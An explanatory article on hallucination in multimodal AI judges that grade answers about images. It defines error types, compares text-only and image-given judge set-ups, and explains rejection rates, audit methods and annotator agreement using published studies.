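# Hallucination in multimodal judges: how models that grade answers about images misreport what the images show

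## What a multimodal judge does and which of its errors count as hallucination

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. Evaluating one requires comparing its answers with the images, which is slow and expensive when people do it. Developers therefore often use another vision-language model as a multimodal judge. The judge receives an image, a question and one or more answers. It returns a verdict, which is a grade, label or preference, and often an explanation, which is not part of the verdict. The answer it grades is the candidate answer, and the model that wrote it is the judged model.

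Like the model it grades, a multimodal judge has to read the image, and it can fail in the same ways. It may miscount, describe objects that are not in the picture, or accept a false claim. Researchers differ on whether all of these errors count as hallucination, and the definition they choose affects what a published error rate means.

The damage an error does depends on how the verdict is used. On a benchmark, the verdict becomes part of a published score. *CHASD* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucination, used GPT-4o to grade answers on a test set called MMHal-Bench. Judges also filter training data, select outputs and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce outputs that earn high grades. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that errors in these uses spread, because the same judge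 helps to shape the next model.

### Inputs, outputs and formats

A multimodal judge needs at least the image, the question and the candidate answer. A prompt in *AnE* (2026), a paper on training multimodal models to reason, lists these three items and asks for a whole number from 0 (no hallucination) to 5, an error type from a fixed list, and an explanation. Other developers add a known correct answer. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded with this answer in its prompt and returned scores on five dimensions and a two-sentence justification. Some developers leave out the image and use a text-only judge, as *VisionThink* (2025) did after finding that text models judged more accurately and hallucinated less.

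A judge doesn't have to explain its verdict. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), a study of how models reason about spatial relations, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each received an image with one sentence about it and replied with a single word: correct, incorrect or unclear. Excluding the "unclear" replies, the two judges agreed on 96.1% of the sentences, but they could both make the same mistakes. Only 24 of the sentences on which they agreed were compared with a human's labels, and 23 matched. A judge that gives one-word replies is cheap to run, but when it makes a mistake, there is no explanation to help work out why.

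A multimodal judge usually gives its verdict in one of three formats, which Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) define formally in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. In scoring, the judge takes a question q, an image v and an answer r, and returns a score s(q, v, r), typically from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and names the better one, sometimes with the option of declaring a tie. In ranking, it puts K answers in order.

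The formats differ in how many calls they need as the number of answers grows. For ten answers, single scores take ten calls and a ranking takes one. Comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the developer shows each pair in both orders to cancel a preference for the first or second position. The weakness of single scores is that the judge must apply the same standard to every answer without seeing them side by side.

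Many tests need only a yes or no. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked their judges for one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", then counted the lower two as "reject" and the upper two as "accept".

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 warning

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic case for such judges in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*. They took 100 captioned images and made a false version of each caption by changing a detail such as a colour, a number or the make of a car. OpenAI's GPT-4V then graded the captions separately and in pairs. Its preferences matched those of human experts on 95% of pairs when it compared the captions directly, and on 86% when the preference came from their separate scores. Random choice would give 33%,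 since a tie was possible. Agreement fell to a little over 50% on generated images, where even people found the differences harder to see.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V scored two titles for a still from the film *The Prince of Egypt*. It gave the correct title 92 points out of 100 and "The Prince of China" 55. The false title scored 37 points lower, but whether 55 amounts to a rejection depends on a threshold that somebody has to set. Zhang and colleagues also praised the explanations that came with the scores. Their evidence was example cases and, for one task, a manual reading of GPT-4V's image descriptions, which gives a favourable impression but no error rate.

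A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested such judges more rigorously in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model). They drew 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, collected answers from several models, and compared the verdicts of eleven judges with human annotations. Annotators agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's pairwise preferences, but with only 69.9% of its scores and 62.1% of its rankings. Some judges used little of the scoring scale. Gemini's scores, for example, clustered around 4 out of 5.

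The annotators also marked hallucinations in the judges' analyses and found them more often in rankings than in the other two formats. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet fully reliable evaluators. The judges they tested are long obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but their practice of checking a judge's text separately from its verdict has lasted.

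### Visual hallucination in ordinary answers

The word has a fairly settled meaning for models that answer questions about images. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define it as content that the image does not support or that contradicts the image. Their annotators sorted such content into:

- inventions, meaning objects, properties or events that are not in the image
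- mischaracterizations, where the thing is there but the description of it is wrong
- misread text
- wrong counts
- a small remainder

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) instead sorts errors by whether they concern objects, attributes or relations. Saying "the cup is left of the plate" when the cup is on the right is a relation error. The survey also separates conflicts with the image from conflicts with established knowledge about the world.

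Mickus and colleagues set rules for three kinds of cases that the definition doesn't settle. A factual claim that nobody could verify from the image counts as hallucination, even if it is true. A hedged phrase such as "it looks like" does not count. An omission doesn't count either, because their test is whether the text is true of the image, not whether it is complete. These rules matter for judges because their explanations are full of hedges and background knowledge, and they often fault an answer for leaving something out.

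### Four errors in a judge

Unlike an ordinary answering model, a judge is given an answer that already describes the image. It can therefore add a false claim of its own, repeat one from the answer, wrongly dispute a true one, or fail to penalize a false one.

Suppose a photograph shows a table with a bowl of three green apples and a knife to the left of the bowl. The question is "What is on the table?" and the candidate answer is "A bowl of three red apples, with a knife to its left." The answer is correct except for the colour of the apples. If the grading rule treats any answer with a false visual claim as wrong, the judge should reject it.

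| Error | Definition | Example of the judge's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | A false statement about the image that the judge makes and the candidate answer does not | "The apples are green, not red. A folded napkin lies beside the bowl." | Reject (right) |
| Repeated error | A false statement about the image that the judge takes over from the candidate answer | "The bowl holds three red apples, and the knife is where the answer puts it." | Accept (wrong) |
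| False denial | A claim that something visible is absent or different | "The apples are green, not red, and there is no knife on the table." | Reject (right) |
| Missed error | A false visual claim in the candidate answer that the judge does not penalise | "The apples are green. The answer names the right objects in the right places." | Accept (wrong) |

In this example, the repeated error and the missed error change the verdict, but the napkin and the vanished knife do not. A judge that repeats an error normally misses it too, because once it has accepted that the apples are red, it has nothing to penalise. A judge can also miss an error without repeating it, as in the last row, where it describes the colour correctly but still accepts the answer.

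The two harmless errors are harmless only because the answer was already wrong. If it had said "green apples", denying the knife would have made the judge reject a correct answer. Inventing the napkin would have done the same if the judge had then faulted the answer for not mentioning it. An error's effect also depends on the grading format. On a five-point scale, an error may change the score by only one point. In a pairwise comparison, missing a false claim need not affect the preference if both answers contain it.

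These types can overlap. A judge that called the apples yellow would be both making a false statement of its own and misdescribing something visible, so anyone counting these errors needs a rule for such cases.

### How verdict and description come apart

A judge can reach the same accept or reject verdict from many different readings of an image, so the verdict carries very little information about how the judge read it. A judge could miss the false colour and reject the answer only because it wrongly denies that the knife is in the image. The verdict would be right, and a check of verdicts would record a success. If the next answer were correct and mentioned the knife, the same misreading would lead the judge to reject it wrongly.

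Conversely, a judge can describe an image correctly and still give the wrong verdict, because describing and grading are separate steps. It may treat a colour error as minor, or give an answer enough credit for fluency to outweigh the mistake. Park and colleagues found judges that answered a direct question about the image correctly but still failed to prefer the correct answer over one with a false visual claim.

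Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they tried to reduce hallucination by making the judges reason through extra steps about the image and the instruction before grading. On a set of difficult cases, this cut hallucinations by 28% to 49%, depending on the format and the step. But on another subset, the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299. These results show that a drop in hallucination is not evidence of better grading, though they don't prove that the drop made grading worse, because the two measurements come from different data.

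A case from the same paper falls outside the four types. Gemini was ranking four answers to a question about the year printed at the top of a magazine. It placed one answer second, citing "additional information" that the event took place in Milan and the name of its organiser, but the answer contains neither. GPT-4V placed the same answer last, for misquoting a date. Gemini's false statement was about the candidate answer, not the image, so anyone auditing a judge's explanations has to compare them with both.

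### Whether a missed error is a hallucination

Chen and colleagues defined hallucination narrowly. They told annotators to look in the judge's analysis for information that does not correspond to reality or is "completely fabricated". Invented details, repeated errors and false denials can all count by that standard, because each adds a false statement to the analysis. A missed error alone does not count, and neither can a one-word reply, because it contains no analysis to check.

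Hallucination has a broader meaning in tests of answering models. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, describes HallusionBench as a test for hallucination that presents "plausible but false claims that models must reject". A model that answers "yes" to such a claim fails the test, even though it has not written a false sentence itself. By this standard, a judge hallucinates whenever it misses an error in the answer it is grading.

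The narrow use is more helpful to somebody who has to repair a judge. In the last row of the table, the judge wrote that the apples were green but still marked "three red apples" as correct. A developer who called this hallucination might try to improve how the judge reads images, when the fault lies in how it grades. There is still a fair argument for the broad use, because marking "three red apples" as correct in effect asserts that the apples are red, and a benchmark score suffers equally whether or not the judge states this explicitly.

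Most measurements nevertheless record missed errors. To count these, a researcher gives the judge answers known to be wrong and records how many it accepts, whereas to count false statements, someone must check the judge's explanations against the images. Researchers who measure accepted errors often use a term other than hallucination. Park and colleagues call the failure "Perceptual Judgment Bias", and Cai and colleagues call the effect of persuasive text on verdicts "plausibility capture". A figure for how often judges "hallucinate" may therefore count either wrong verdicts or false statements in explanations, which are not interchangeable measures.

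### Correct and incorrect rejection rates

Cai and colleagues use a pair of rates to describe a judge's verdicts:

- correct rejection rate (CRR) = Pr(judge rejects | the answer is wrong)
- incorrect rejection rate (IRR) = Pr(judge rejects | the answer is correct)

A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that rejected everything would score 100% on both. In their tests on answers without supporting explanations, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B had the highest CRR of the fourteen judges, 66.7%, but it also rejected 60.7% of the correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly fewer of the wrong answers, 61.5%, but only 9.5% of the correct ones, which makes it a far more useful judge.

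The fourteen judges had an average CRR of 42.4% and an average IRR of 23.3%, so on average they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The test material was demanding, with 96 wrong and 84 correct answers by GPT-5.4 mini to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucination. The judges did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Both rates are conditional on whether the answer was right. Someone filtering training data needs to know how much of the accepted material is bad, which also depends on how much bad material went in. *Prism* (2026), which trains a model on its own outputs after a judge has vetted them, reports the counts needed to calculate that share. Human annotators examined 400 reasoning chains and found 146 flawed. The judge rejected 111 of those, a CRR of 76%, and wrongly rejected 46 of the 254 sound chains, an IRR of 18%. Of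 the 243 chains it accepted, 35 were flawed, or 14.4%. If half the chains had been flawed and the two rates had stayed the same, that share would have been about 23%.

CRR also counts every rejection of a wrong answer as a success, even when the judge rejected it because it failed to see a knife in the image. The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts is therefore a lower limit on the share it misjudged, and IRR captures false denials only when they lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

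## Deciding what the judge is shown

Before choosing a model or writing a prompt, a developer has to decide what information the judge will receive. Some developers withhold the image on purpose because they trust a text model that has the right answer more than a vision-language model that has the image. Evidence supports both showing and withholding the image, and most of it comes from different kinds of task.

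### Four set-ups

The photograph of the three green apples can again serve as an example, with the question "What colour are the apples?" A text-only judge receives the question, the candidate answer, and either the reference answer "green" or a paragraph describing the table, the bowl, the apples and the knife. A judge that receives the photograph may also receive the reference answer. Otherwise, it must work out the colour itself.

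A text-only judge can make all four of the errors defined earlier, even though it never sees the photograph. Suppose the candidate answer is "Green, and there is a folded napkin beside the bowl." The judge cannot tell from the reference whether there is a napkin. If there is no napkin and the judge accepts the answer, it has missed an error, and it has also repeated the error if its explanation mentions the napkin. If there is a napkin and the judge objects to it, the judge has made a false denial. The judge may also invent a detail of its own if it writes an explanation.

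| Set-up | How the four errors arise | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only, reference answer | Few errors on the point the reference covers, unless the reference is wrong. On other details, missed and repeated errors if the judge is lenient, false denials if it is strict. Invented details only if it writes an explanation | A reference for each question, no image to process |
| Text-only, written description | The same errors, wherever the description has a gap or a mistake. Invented details when the judge fills in the scene | Writing and checking a description of each image, then a long text in every call |
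| Image, no reference | All four, on any part of the answer, because the judge may misread the image | An image in every call, no annotation |
| Image, reference answer | All four on details outside the reference. The judge may also reject correct answers for differing from the reference | An image in every call and a reference for each question |

Models process input in units called tokens, and the number of tokens an image takes up depends on the model. *VisionThink* reports that a smartphone photo of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels takes up 576 tokens in the older model LLaVA 1.5 and 2,678 in Qwen2.5-VL. A 700-word description takes up roughly 900 tokens, so replacing the photo with text would save about two thirds of the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL but would use more tokens than the photo in LLaVA 1.5. A one-word reference takes up very few tokens.

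### The case for withholding the image

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, chose a text-only judge for RefoMB, a benchmark of 120 images and 360 instructions. They gave GPT-4 a written description of each image instead of showing the image to GPT-4V, because they found that GPT-4V kept misjudging which objects were present and how many there were. They published no error rate for GPT-4V as a judge, so a developer can't use their observation to predict how a current judge would do.

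GPT-4V drafted the descriptions from six different prompts, GPT-4 merged the drafts, and human annotators corrected the errors and added missing details. At least two graduate students verified each description, which went through three or more rounds of changes. The descriptions averaged 706 words. GPT-4V's misreadings could still get into the drafts, but people had a chance to remove them before grading began. If GPT-4V had been the judge, the same misreadings could have affected every verdict.

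A human annotator agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts on RefoMB. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 had only a human answer and a list of objects, the figure was 85 of 100. RefoMB's fuller descriptions probably helped, but the formats also differed. RefoMB's judge compared two answers, whereas for MMHal-Bench Yu and colleagues derived preferences from separate scores, which produced 34 ties, compared with 9 on RefoMB.

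The same team did use the image when it labelled training data. It split each answer into single claims and had a vision-language model give a yes-or-no judgment on each. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting preferences, compared with 66.7% when a model scored whole answers. A judge that sees the image may therefore struggle partly because it has to assess too much at once.

*VisionThink* used a simpler text-only judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's prediction, and returned 0 or 1. These verdicts served as rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper uses a chart question to show why a fixed rule would be inadequate. The recorded answer was 47, meaning 47 per cent, and the usual scoring program rejected "47%" and "0.47" but accepted "46", which was within its 5% tolerance. A language model can recognise that "47%" is correct.

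*VisionThink* reports no misclassifications in a user study of 1,000 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%. But the result applies to a narrow kind of task. When the team assembled 130,000 questions for a larger training run, it removed those without a unique answer, including requests to describe an image. A short reference would be least useful for such questions.

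*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) reports a similar result. The study tested whether misleading text makes models ignore an image. Half of its 998 cases used pictures that defy common sense, such as an ancient warrior with an electric guitar. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers using a statement of what the picture showed, without the picture itself. One of the two researchers audited 719 of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and accepted 718.

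The auditor could see the judge's label before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. More importantly, the auditor checked the label only against the recorded truth, which Gemini 3 Flash had written and nobody had independently checked against the image. If the record had wrongly called the guitar a lute, a judge that accepted "lute" would have been correct by this standard. The audit is good evidence that a language model can compare two short texts, but it doesn't measure how often the recorded truth was wrong.

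Lai and Huang's judge also received the misleading text and a note on whether it was true, false or irrelevant. When they removed both, the new grades matched the original ones in 90.2% of 1,799 cases, and in only 85.7% of those with false text. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so most of the changes in grades cancelled out. Such changes may be acceptable for a benchmark average, but they matter to someone who uses individual verdicts to filter data. Developers should be as careful about the extra text they give a judge as they are about the image.

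### What a text-only judge cannot know

Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2024) that several benchmarks give the judge far too little information to recognise a hallucination. In their example, a picture has the caption "four puppies placed on a light blue rug". When asked how many puppies there are, the model replies, "There are four labradoodle puppies", but the caption doesn't give a breed.

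The reply states the number of dogs and their breed. A text-only judge can confirm the number from the caption, but the caption doesn't give the breed. If one photograph showed four labradoodles and another showed four beagles on the same rug, the caption would fit both, and the judge would receive the same text for each.

In the earlier notation, an image-given judge computes s(q, v, r), while a text-only judge computes s(q, d, r), which replaces the image v with a description d. Changing v while d stays the same cannot change the text-only judge's score, so if it gives one fixed verdict, it must be wrong about one of the two photographs. If it rejects such answers with probability p whether the breed is right or wrong, its CRR and IRR are both p over matched pairs like this one. A stricter prompt raises both rates together and makes the judge no better at telling true details from false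 ones. The judge could still guess from how plausible a detail sounds, but that guess would not depend on the picture.

Developers often settle such cases with a general rule. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) told GPT-4o-mini to accept "consistent additional details" and to reject an answer only if it conflicted with the reference. Under that rule, an answer that calls the puppies labradoodles passes even if they are beagles. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 to count anything absent from the description as a hallucination, so the same answer fails even if the puppies are labradoodles.

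The lenient rule is reasonable when the benchmark only checks whether the model got the requested fact right, but it can't measure hallucination in the rest of the answer. The strict rule needs a nearly complete description of the image. One of RefoMB's descriptions, of a family crossing a street, is 747 words long. It covers their clothes, their hair, an umbrella and a manhole cover, but not their shoes, so an answer that described the shoes accurately would count as hallucinating. The prompt also offers GPT-4 an imaginary tip of $100,000 for each additional hallucination it finds, which may encourage it to report too many.

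Prabhu and colleagues show a case from MMHal-Bench in which GPT-4 penalised a correct answer for including details that the reference lacked. Such penalties put models that give more true detail at a disadvantage, so a comparison of hallucination rates may partly reflect how brief each model is.

Their own benchmark, PROVE, starts from fuller captions, which people wrote in three stages and which average 136 words. A language model breaks each candidate answer into small claims. For claim i, the program measures its similarity to the closest fact in the caption, cᵢ, and a separate vision model estimates the probability that the image supports it, pᵢ. For an answer with n claims, the truthfulness score is

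truthfulness = (1/n) × Σᵢ max(cᵢ, pᵢ).

In the puppy example, the number of puppies would score well against the caption, while the score for the breed would depend mainly on the image. So even with detailed captions, Prabhu and colleagues used the image to check whatever the text left out. The drawback is that the formula takes the maximum, so a false claim scores high if either source wrongly supports it. The vision model's misreadings can therefore still let hallucinations through.

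### A test of both choices at once

Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash as judges, with and without the image, and with and without a reference answer. The judges had to identify unsafe answers to prompts that are dangerous only in combination with a picture. One prompt pairs the question "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train. The researchers checked the judges' verdicts against human ratings of 400 answers from five models.

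In the table, recall is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flagged, which is its CRR for this task. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered unsafe. Macro F1 combines the two measures and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes.

| Judge | Input | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Text and reference | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
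| Gemini-3-Flash | Image | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Image and reference | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | Text only | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | Text and reference | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | Image and reference | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Without a reference, both judges did better when they had the image. Noe and colleagues write that the image also helped in every setting with a reference, but their figures for GPT-4o show a tie at 0.66. Gemini's advantage from having the image along with a reference was 0.03, about as large as the variation between runs. The reference probably supplied much of the information in the image, since a reference answer that warns against jumping in front of trains also reveals what "this" refers to.

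When the two judges saw the image but no reference, their recall ranged from 0.24 to 0.34, so they missed 66% to 76% of the unsafe answers. Adding a reference roughly doubled GPT-4o's recall but also made it flag far more safe answers as unsafe. For every 100 unsafe answers, it would catch 70 instead of 34, while its false alarms would rise from about 40 to more than 160.

The researchers traced many of those false alarms to brief answers. GPT-4o penalised a short but safe "No" because the reference answer was more detailed. Gemini did not do this, so developers should test each judge for it. Even with a reference answer, the judges' agreement with human ratings was 0.45 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.68 between two human annotators.

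The study also compared the judges' average scores with people's when the judges had both the image and the reference. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o scored answers from GPT-5, a model of its own family, 0.85 points higher than people did. This was its largest overestimate, and Noe and colleagues take it as a clear sign of self-preference. But GPT-4o also overrated another model by 0.71 points, so self-preference may account for only a small part of the gap. Gemini-3-Flash overrated all five models, by 0.36 to 1.08 points. Either pattern could distort a ranking, and both occurred even though the judges had the image and the reference.

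These results measure safety, not visual accuracy. In 38 answers, the model had plainly misrecognised the image, yet people rated 29 of them safe. One model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a fictional 100,000-yen note but still correctly warned that counterfeiting is a crime. The study is good evidence for showing the judge the image when it needs it to understand the question, but it doesn't establish that a judge that sees the image will notice false visual details.

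### Matching the set-up to the task

The two sides conflict less than they appear to. *VisionThink*, like Lai and Huang, compared short answers with a reference answer, so the judge mainly had to decide whether the two meant the same thing. An image adds little to that comparison and gives the judge something to misread. Prabhu and colleagues looked at answers that go beyond the reference answer, and Noe and colleagues looked at questions that make no sense without the picture. In both cases, the judge needs information that the text doesn't contain.

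For short answers with a known truth, a text-only judge with a reference is the better default, provided someone has checked a sample of the references against the images. A simple program that handles the easy cases can lower the cost further. *Beyond Modality Preference* called its judge only when text matching was inconclusive. Such a program also needs testing, because "The apples are not green" would match the reference "green" and never reach the judge.

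A judge grading open-ended descriptions needs to see the image, because no practical reference covers every true statement an answer might make. If a thorough description of the image already exists, it can settle the claims it covers, and a judge that sees the image can check the rest. Fewer claims then depend on the judge's reading of the image, although someone still has to split each answer into separate claims.

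Often there is no reference, for example when users upload their own photographs, so the judge has only the image to rely on. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) gives the judge the image, the instruction and two answers, with a prompt to penalise claims that the image contradicts or doesn't support. This needs no annotation, but judges are not very accurate at such comparisons. *MJ1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro reached only 70% to 76% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which also includes tasks such as image editing. Newer models may do better, but a developer should have people label a sample to check a judge against before relying on it.

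Giving the judge both the image and a reference suits questions that depend on the picture, but the judge may still follow a wrong reference over the image. When Lai and Huang paired strange images with false sentences, GPT-5.1 answered only 7.9% of the questions correctly, even though the prompt told it to trust the image over the text. It scored 68.0% on a smaller set with false sentences from a different generator. GPT-5.1 was answering questions, not grading, but a wrong reference could mislead a judge in the same way.

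| What needs grading | What to show the judge | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer with one known truth, where extra details don't matter | Reference answer, no image | A sample of references against the images |
| A short answer where extra details must also be true | Reference answer for the requested fact, image for everything else | Whether the judge rejects true additions |
| An open description, with a detailed written description available | Written description first, then the image for claims it doesn't cover | Gaps in the description and the judge's misreadings |
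| An open description with no reference material | Image only | Verdicts against human labels on a sample |
| An answer to a question that makes sense only with the picture | Image and reference answer | Whether the judge penalises brief but correct answers |

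## Checking what the judge says about the image

A judge that receives the right material can still describe it wrongly. People can find these mistakes directly by checking each statement in the judge's explanations against the image. Very few published studies have done anything close to this, so a developer who wants to know how often a particular judge makes such mistakes will usually have to measure it.

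The figure covers only what the judge wrote. An explanation may leave out what decided the verdict, or it may mention an error that doesn't affect the score. Planted errors make the second problem easier to test. Even when false statements don't affect the verdict, they do harm if users read the explanations or a developer trains a model on them.

### Splitting and labelling an explanation

The auditor starts with a random sample of verdicts from the judge's normal work and keeps each explanation with its image, question and candidate answer. The auditor also checks that every call included the image, since a judge may describe an image it never received.

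The next step is to split each explanation into statements that can be true or false on their own. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026) did this in *VISEXMEM* with the captions and prompts in AGITA-Bench, their set of 600 image-text pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol split the texts into 8,735 claims without receiving the images, so it could not adjust a claim to fit the picture. It was instructed to keep each attribute with the person or thing it describes, as in "woman wears blue" and "man wears red", and never to list "blue" and "red" alone. Human annotators considered 93.35% of the claims reasonable as written.

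Judges' explanations often endorse part of an answer without repeating it, so they need an extra rule. When a judge writes "The answer places the knife correctly," the auditor should write out what this implies about the knife's position in the image. Otherwise the count will miss many errors that the judge carries over from the answer. A claim about the answer rather than the image, such as "The answer never mentions the bowl," belongs in a separate tally.

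People then label each statement as supported, contradicted or not checkable. They should do this before they see the candidate answer or the verdict, since either could influence them. Once the labels are final, the auditor uses the candidate answer to sort the contradicted statements, looking first for repeated errors, then for false denials, and counting the rest as invented details. This order gives each contradicted statement exactly one type. For example, if the apples are green, the answer calls them red and the judge calls them yellow, the judge has made a false denial.

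Suppose the photograph again shows three green apples in a bowl with a knife to its left, and the candidate answer is "A bowl of three red apples, with a knife to its right." The judge rejects the answer and writes: "The knife is placed correctly, but the apples are green, and there are only two. A folded napkin lies beside the bowl. The apples seem freshly washed. The answer never mentions the bowl."

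| Statement | Label | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The knife is to the right of the bowl | Contradicted | Repeated error |
| The apples are green | Supported | |
| There are two apples | Contradicted | False denial |
| A folded napkin lies beside the bowl | Contradicted | Invented detail |
| The apples are freshly washed | Not checkable, hedged | |
| The answer never mentions the bowl | Separate tally (false) | |

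The verdict is right, yet three of the five statements about the image are false.

The error rate depends on how finely the auditor splits the text into claims. A worked example in AGITA-Bench has a caption about a black dog on a sofa with a red ball near its paws, but the dog is brown and there is no ball. Annotators could judge eleven of the caption's twelve claims. Four of the eleven (36%) are false, one because of the dog's color and three because of the missing ball ("ball", "red ball" and "red ball near the dog's front paws"). If the auditor counts the ball once and drops the two claims that depend on it, two of nine claims (22%) are false. Counting once is the better rule for a judge's explanations because it stops a single invented object from dominating the total, but the auditor must apply the same rule to every judge in the comparison.

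### Hedged and uncheckable statements

AGITA-Bench's claim-level statistics exclude claims that annotators could not judge, such as one about the posture of a dog whose lower body was outside the frame. These claims made up 2.07% of the total. Mickus and colleagues, by contrast, count unverifiable factual claims as hallucinations but leave hedges unmarked.

A judge that confidently names the town where a photograph was taken may be right, but someone relying on its explanation can't confirm it. Counting such uncheckable statements as hallucinations and leaving them out are both defensible, so it is safest to report them separately and let readers add them to the count if they wish.

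Hedges need more care in a judge's explanation than in an ordinary answer. In a caption, "the apples appear to be red" honestly expresses doubt. But if a judge writes it and then accepts the answer "three red apples", the judge has acted on the claim as if it were certain. The auditor should therefore label the statement as though it had no hedge and record the hedge in a separate column. The main rate can then exclude hedged statements, and a second rate can include them. If the two differ a lot, the judge is hedging claims that are often false, and prompting it to sound more cautious would improve the main rate without improving how it reads images.

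### Three rates and a worked example

The labels support three rates, which answer different questions:

- statement error rate = false statements / all statements about the image
- affected-explanation rate = explanations with at least one false statement / all explanations
- affected share of correct verdicts = correct verdicts whose explanation contains a false statement / all correct verdicts

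In a hypothetical audit of 200 verdicts, the judge's explanations contain 640 statements about the images, of which 48 are false. The statement error rate is therefore 48/640, or 7.5%. The false statements are spread across 36 explanations, so 36/200, or 18%, of explanations contain at least one false statement.

A sample of 200 leaves considerable uncertainty. For a proportion p from n explanations, the 95% Wilson interval is

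(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.18 and n = 200, this gives about 13% to 24%. The same formula would give too narrow a range for the statement error rate, because it assumes that the 640 statements are independent. A judge that misreads one part of an image may well make several false statements about it. The usual remedy is to resample whole explanations many times, recalculate the rate each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

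Someone has to establish which verdicts were correct before measuring how often those verdicts come with false statements about the image. Suppose 160 of the 200 were correct, and 20 of those came with a false statement, a rate of 12.5%. The other 16 explanations with false statements accompanied the 40 wrong verdicts, a rate of 40%. A gap that wide would suggest that misreadings contribute to wrong verdicts, though hard images could also cause both.

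Comparisons between judges should start from the statement error rate, because the affected-explanation rate depends on explanation length. If 7.5% of statements were false and errors were independent, an explanation with three statements would contain at least one error about 21% of the time, and one with ten statements about 54% of the time. A verbose judge can therefore look much worse than a terse one that is no more accurate per statement. The affected-explanation rate still matters when users see the explanations, since they receive them whole.

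### How much annotators agree

False statements are uncommon, so two annotators can agree on most labels and still often disagree about which statements are false. Suppose each marks 48 of the 640 statements as false, with 32 in common. They agree on 608 labels (95%), but on only half of the 64 statements that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa is only 0.64. The statement error rate would be 5% if both annotators had to mark a statement and 10% if one were enough. An audit should state which rule it used, and preferably have a third person settle the disagreements.

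Mickus and colleagues correct for chance in a way that doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, because the proportion of hallucinations varies across their sets of answers. In the example above, their method would give 0.90 instead of 0.64. Both figures are valid, but 0.90 is far more reassuring, so it helps to publish the raw counts as well.

Some of the disagreement between annotators in published data is about where a false claim begins and ends. In one case from Mickus and colleagues, a model replied in French that a black sheep was grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked something as invented, but one marked four short passages, another two longer ones, and the third the entire answer. Splitting the text into statements before annotation removes this problem because everyone labels the same units.

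People still disagree about what the images show. Seven annotators labelled a shared set of 460 claims in AGITA-Bench on a scale from 0 to 4, and their pairwise kappa averaged 0.56, with individual pairs ranging from 0.39 to 0.72. An auditor who employs a single annotator cannot tell how closely that annotator would agree with others.

### What studies of judges' explanations have found

Roy and colleagues provide a much more recent human check than the 2024 annotations by Chen and colleagues, in a paper mainly about VisExMEM, an evaluator that scores how well a caption matches an image. VisExMEM splits the caption into claims, locates the relevant region of the image for each, estimates how strongly the image supports the claim, and averages these estimates to get the overall score. It writes its explanation afterwards from the same records, so the explanation cannot change the score.

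The study used 300 image-caption pairs, each with an explanation from four evaluators, for a total of 1,200 explanations. Two of the evaluators, EXPERT and VIEScore, are earlier tools that explain their scores. The other two were GPT-5.6 Sol and the 9-billion-parameter version of VisExMEM. Three master's students rated the explanations without knowing which evaluator had written them. They also answered yes, no or unsure to whether an explanation made a specific factual statement that the image or caption contradicted or did not support.

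| Evaluator | Explanations with unsupported content | Usefulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.1% | 4.85 |
| VisExMEM-9B | 10.3% | 4.75 |
| EXPERT | 27.5% | 3.65 |
| VIEScore | 83.7% | 2.13 |

The large gaps are convincing, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over VisExMEM-9B is not. If each rate rests on about 300 explanations, the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 6% to 12% and 7% to 14%. Agreement on this question was also modest. On the 30 pairs that all three students rated, their kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.59 for the quality ratings.

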